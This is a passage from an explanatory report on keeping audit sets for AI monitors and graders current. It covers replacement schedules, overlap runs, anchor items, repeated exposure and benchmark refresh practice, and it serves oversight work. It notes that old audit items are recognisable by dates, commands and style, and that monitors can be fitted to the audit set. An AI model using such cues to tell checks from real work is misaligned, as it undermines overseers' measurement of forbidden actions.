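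Shrinking the audit set may be a better way to save money than refreshing it less often. Halving it from 2,000 items to 1,000 would halve the labelling. With 500 forbidden items instead of 1,000, the margin of error on a 90% catch rate would grow from about 1.9 percentage points to 2.6. Keeping all 2,000 items for six months would save as much labour, but the AUC would rise to 0.75.

### Replacing items gradually or all at once

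The company can replace 667 items each month or all 2,000 every three months. Both schedules retire an item after three months, but the ages in the set differ:

| | 667 items each month | 2,000 items every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Ages just after a replacement | One third each at 0, 1 and 2 months | All new |
| Ages just before the next replacement | One third each at 1, 2 and 3 months | All 3 months |
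| Average age over time | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Labelling | 111 hours every month | 333 hours every third month |

If the company replaces a third of the audit set each month, the average item is always between one and two months old, so age affects every month's score about equally. If it replaces the whole set every three months, the average age rises from zero to three months and then drops back to zero. The score could drift up or down for three months and then jump when the set is replaced, and an engineer might mistake this for a change in the monitor.

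Replacing the whole set at once works better for a planned event, such as a model launch. If the company schedules its refresh for 1 July, the set is current on the new model's first day. With monthly batches, some of the old model's responses would stay in the set until September.

### Keeping scores comparable

A score on new items measures how the grader or monitor performs on current traffic, but the owner can't compare it directly with last quarter's score because the new items may be easier or harder. Keeping the same items makes scores comparable, but the set becomes outdated as traffic changes.

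Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, measured how far a revision can move scores. They studied Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for coding agents in which users had reported dozens of defects within months of its release. They repaired 28 tasks, 43% of which had problems caused by outside changes, for example to a software package or website, and ran 19 agents on both versions. The rankings were similar (rank correlation 0.958), but some scores rose by more than ten percentage points, and the two weakest agents did worse on the repaired version.

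So a revised set may not matter much to an owner who only wants to know which of two monitors is better, but it does matter to one who wants to know how many forbidden actions a monitor misses. The repaired Terminal-Bench has its own version number, 2.1, and an audit set should have one too. The comparison is limited because Terminal-Bench tasks run on live software, so an outside change can make them unsolvable. An audit item is a finished transcript and can't break in this way, although its label can become wrong.

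A period of overlap puts two sets on the same scale. Suppose the company replaces both its September items and its monitor in December, and runs both monitors on both sets. These are invented catch rates:

| | September items | December items |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 90% | 85% |
| New monitor | 91% | 87% |

The old monitor catches 90% of the September items but only 85% of the December items, so the December items are five points harder for it. The new monitor catches 87% of the December items, which makes it two points better than the old one on current work. Without the overlap, the company would see only the fall from 90% (old monitor, September items) to 87% (new monitor, December items) and might conclude that the new monitor is worse.

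*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains the principle, which comes from educational testing. Examiners can link two tests through questions that appear in both, or through people who take both. In the overlap, the monitors play the role of the people who take both tests. This requires more runs but no new labels, and the old monitor must still be available. If the company runs the items separately from its traffic, it can finish the overlap in a day. If it mixes them into real work at one per 1,000 inputs, each set takes two million inputs.

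### Anchor items

Anchor items provide the other kind of link, because they stay in the audit set through several refreshes. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a set of fixed items with frozen human labels. The judge rescores one of these items at regular intervals. Changes in the incoming work can't affect them, so if their scores change by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed. If scores on incoming work change but anchor scores don't, the incoming work is the likelier cause.

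With a small number of anchors, the company can detect only large changes. Suppose it keeps 200 forbidden anchors, and after an update the monitor misses 12 that it used to catch and catches 4 that it used to miss. Its catch rate on the anchors has fallen by four percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.9, so the company can barely tell that the monitor has become worse.

More anchors would give a more precise answer, but they are the oldest items in the set, and each takes the place of a current one. By December, January's anchors are easy to recognise by their old dates, commands and writing style. A new monitor might also have been trained on more information about the products in them, or on copies of the anchors themselves. Its score on the anchors could then rise without any improvement on current work.

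Some anchors also become unusable. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), which covers test questions that change over time, removes anchors with unstable statistical estimates before linking two periods. The owner of an audit set should at least remove anchors whose correct verdict has changed.

The company could replace a quarter of its anchors every three months, so that each one stays for a year. Consecutive periods would then share most of their anchors. But a comparison over a longer time would depend on a chain of links between consecutive periods, and each link adds some error. If each link had an independent margin of error of 2 points, four links together would have a margin of 2 × √4 = 4 points.

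Old anchor items stand out in live traffic, so it is safer to run them separately and leave them out of the main score. A separate run also lets the engineer hold the stated date constant, since a new date alone can change a model's answers.

### Repeated exposure

People learn to recognise checks that they see often. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports that when a crowdsourcing job uses a small pool of check questions, the questions repeat and workers flag them. One remedy is to generate new check questions with software. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends that checks have a similar format to ordinary questions, because otherwise annotators can put effort only into the checks.

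Airport security offers more detailed evidence. At many airports, software inserts X-ray images of weapons and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, then records whether the security officer finds them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests from a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of the images every year. At 10% a year, replacing every image would take ten years.

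The officers' average hit rate rose over the four years. As more of them came close to a perfect score, it became harder to tell the best officers from the others. The number of tests per officer needed for a basic level of reliability increased from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers had become better at their job or remembered the images. Memory is plausible, because an officer took an average of 345 tests every half-year and each weapon or other object appeared in four images. Anyone who stayed for all four years would have seen many objects repeatedly.

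The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Officers who did well on the inserted images tended to do better in these covert tests too. But they caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than on the images. The inserted images were therefore useful for comparing officers but overstated how many real threats the officers would find.

Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more images, starting with the easiest, when the average hit rate approaches 90%. This makes sense for a test that has to distinguish between officers, but it would distort an audit that estimates an error rate. If the company removed the items that its monitor always catches, the measured catch rate would fall even though neither the monitor nor the traffic had changed.

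Crowd workers and security officers remember earlier checks, and the officers also learn immediately whether an image was a test. A monitor with fixed weights and no stored memory doesn't retain earlier checks or receive that feedback, so the comparison with people doesn't hold in this respect.

Exposure comes from what the company does with the audit items. Engineers might train the next monitor on logs that contain them, or rewrite the current monitor's instructions until it passes items it used to fail, which fits the instructions to the audit set without any training. The audit set's owner should therefore retire items after events like these, not after a fixed number of uses, and keep a separate set for improving the monitor.

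### Benchmarks that promise regular updates

In *LiveBench*, a general test of language models, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) planned to replace an average of one sixth of the questions every month, so that the whole benchmark would be new about every six months. They hold back new questions for a month, which keeps a sixth of the benchmark private, and prioritize replacing the oldest and easiest tasks. The first update added 90 questions and replaced none. The second replaced 132 of 1,000, or about 13%, slightly less than a sixth.

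*Position* (2026) describes the same monthly schedule, but that doesn't show that every update took place. It counts seven categories of question, up from the original six. The software also needs upkeep. The original package breaks on versions of Python later than 3.10, according to UK Government BEIS's *LiveBench*, the documentation for another version of the test.

The programming test LiveCodeBench shows how a refresh schedule can lapse. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) introduced the test with a promise to keep adding new problems from online programming contests. According to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, the first release had 400 problems dated up to March 2024, and the sixth had 1,055 dated up to April 2025. By 10 July 2026, there was still no seventh release.

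Researchers still use the old problems. *USA* (2026) tests models on the sixth release and selects problems from a recent period to reduce overlap with training data. But if a model's training data runs to June 2026, even the newest problems predate that cutoff by more than a year, so selecting recent ones doesn't work. The *LiveCodeBench* results page from Vals AI, a company that runs AI benchmarks, lists a top score of 90.52% on 1 September 2026. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because scores have saturated.

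LiveCodeBench's dates are still useful for detecting whether a model has already seen test problems. Researchers can plot a model's accuracy by the month each problem appeared. According to systems-analysis.ru, several models' scores on LeetCode problems fell abruptly around the models' training cutoffs or release dates. The models had probably seen some of the earlier problems in training, although the later ones may also have been harder. An owner who dates every audit item can make the same plot for a grader.

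These benchmarks publish their questions, so they renew them mainly to keep models from learning the answers in training. The owner of an audit set can keep its items private but has to match them to production traffic, which neither benchmark tries to do. New audit items also take more work to label, because a person may have to decide whether an agent had permission to delete a file, while a contest problem comes with a way to check the solution.

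*RealClawBench* (2026) is closer to an audit set because it builds its tasks from real sessions between developers and agents. Its method produced a usable automatic scorer for 14.6% of candidate sessions when applied unchanged to later logs, compared with 12.9% for the original logs. The paper proposes fixed releases to compare models and later versions to track current demand. The owner of an audit set could likewise keep each quarter's set for comparisons and use only the newest for the main score.

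### Published schedules for graders

Researchers recommend checking graders regularly, but often with the same items. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed audit set whenever the provider, model version or settings change. For long studies, it also suggests periodic checks, for example every quarter. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends repeating checks of AI judges as models change.

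Rerunning old items can miss a decline caused by new traffic. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with human standards because the cases it receives change. The paper describes software that decides when to revise a judge's prompt, and finds the best timing depends on the model and the cost.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) uses two sets. The set for testing human raters receives new examples from disagreements that reviewers have settled, and the set for testing new releases of the judge stays fixed.

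*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) comes closest to a refresh schedule for a grader. Its LLM judge checks short texts that explain why a service recommends a title. Every week, the team samples about 300 texts, favoring newly added titles, and at least three people label each one. The team adjusts the judge if it agrees with the majority less closely than individual raters do. During a large online test, the judge never fell below that standard. This schedule would be labor-intensive for agent transcripts, since 900 labels at ten minutes each would take 150 hours a week.

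None of these papers sets a maximum age for a grader's or monitor's audit items. AI companies, regulators or standards bodies may have such rules outside the research literature.

### A combined procedure

An owner can use the four rules together, in this order:

1. Compare new items with traffic from the same month before using them. If the AUC is already above the limit, change how the engineers make the items.
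2. Measure the AUC of items of different ages and use it to set a maximum age.
3. Replace the oldest items every month, and match the new ones to the current task mix. Don't select items according to whether the monitor gets them right.
4. Before a planned change of model, tool or input format, prepare replacements for the affected items and put them into use on the day of the change.
5. Measure each age group every month. If one passes the limit early, replace it and look for an unannounced change.
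6. Check the remaining labels against current rules, and retire any item that the company has used to train or adjust the monitor.
7. When the items change, run the same monitor on the old and new ones. When the monitor changes, run both monitors on the same items and on the anchors. Record the version of the set and of the monitor with every score.

In the running example, the planned change on 1 July would be the hardest to handle. Replacing all 2,000 responses at once would take 333 hours of labelling, three times the hours available each month. If the company couldn't spare the time, it could replace 667 items and base its July score on those alone. With about 333 forbidden items and a catch rate of 90%, the margin of error would be about 3.2 percentage points instead of 1.9 until the next batches arrived. The score would still measure how well the monitor judges the new model's work.
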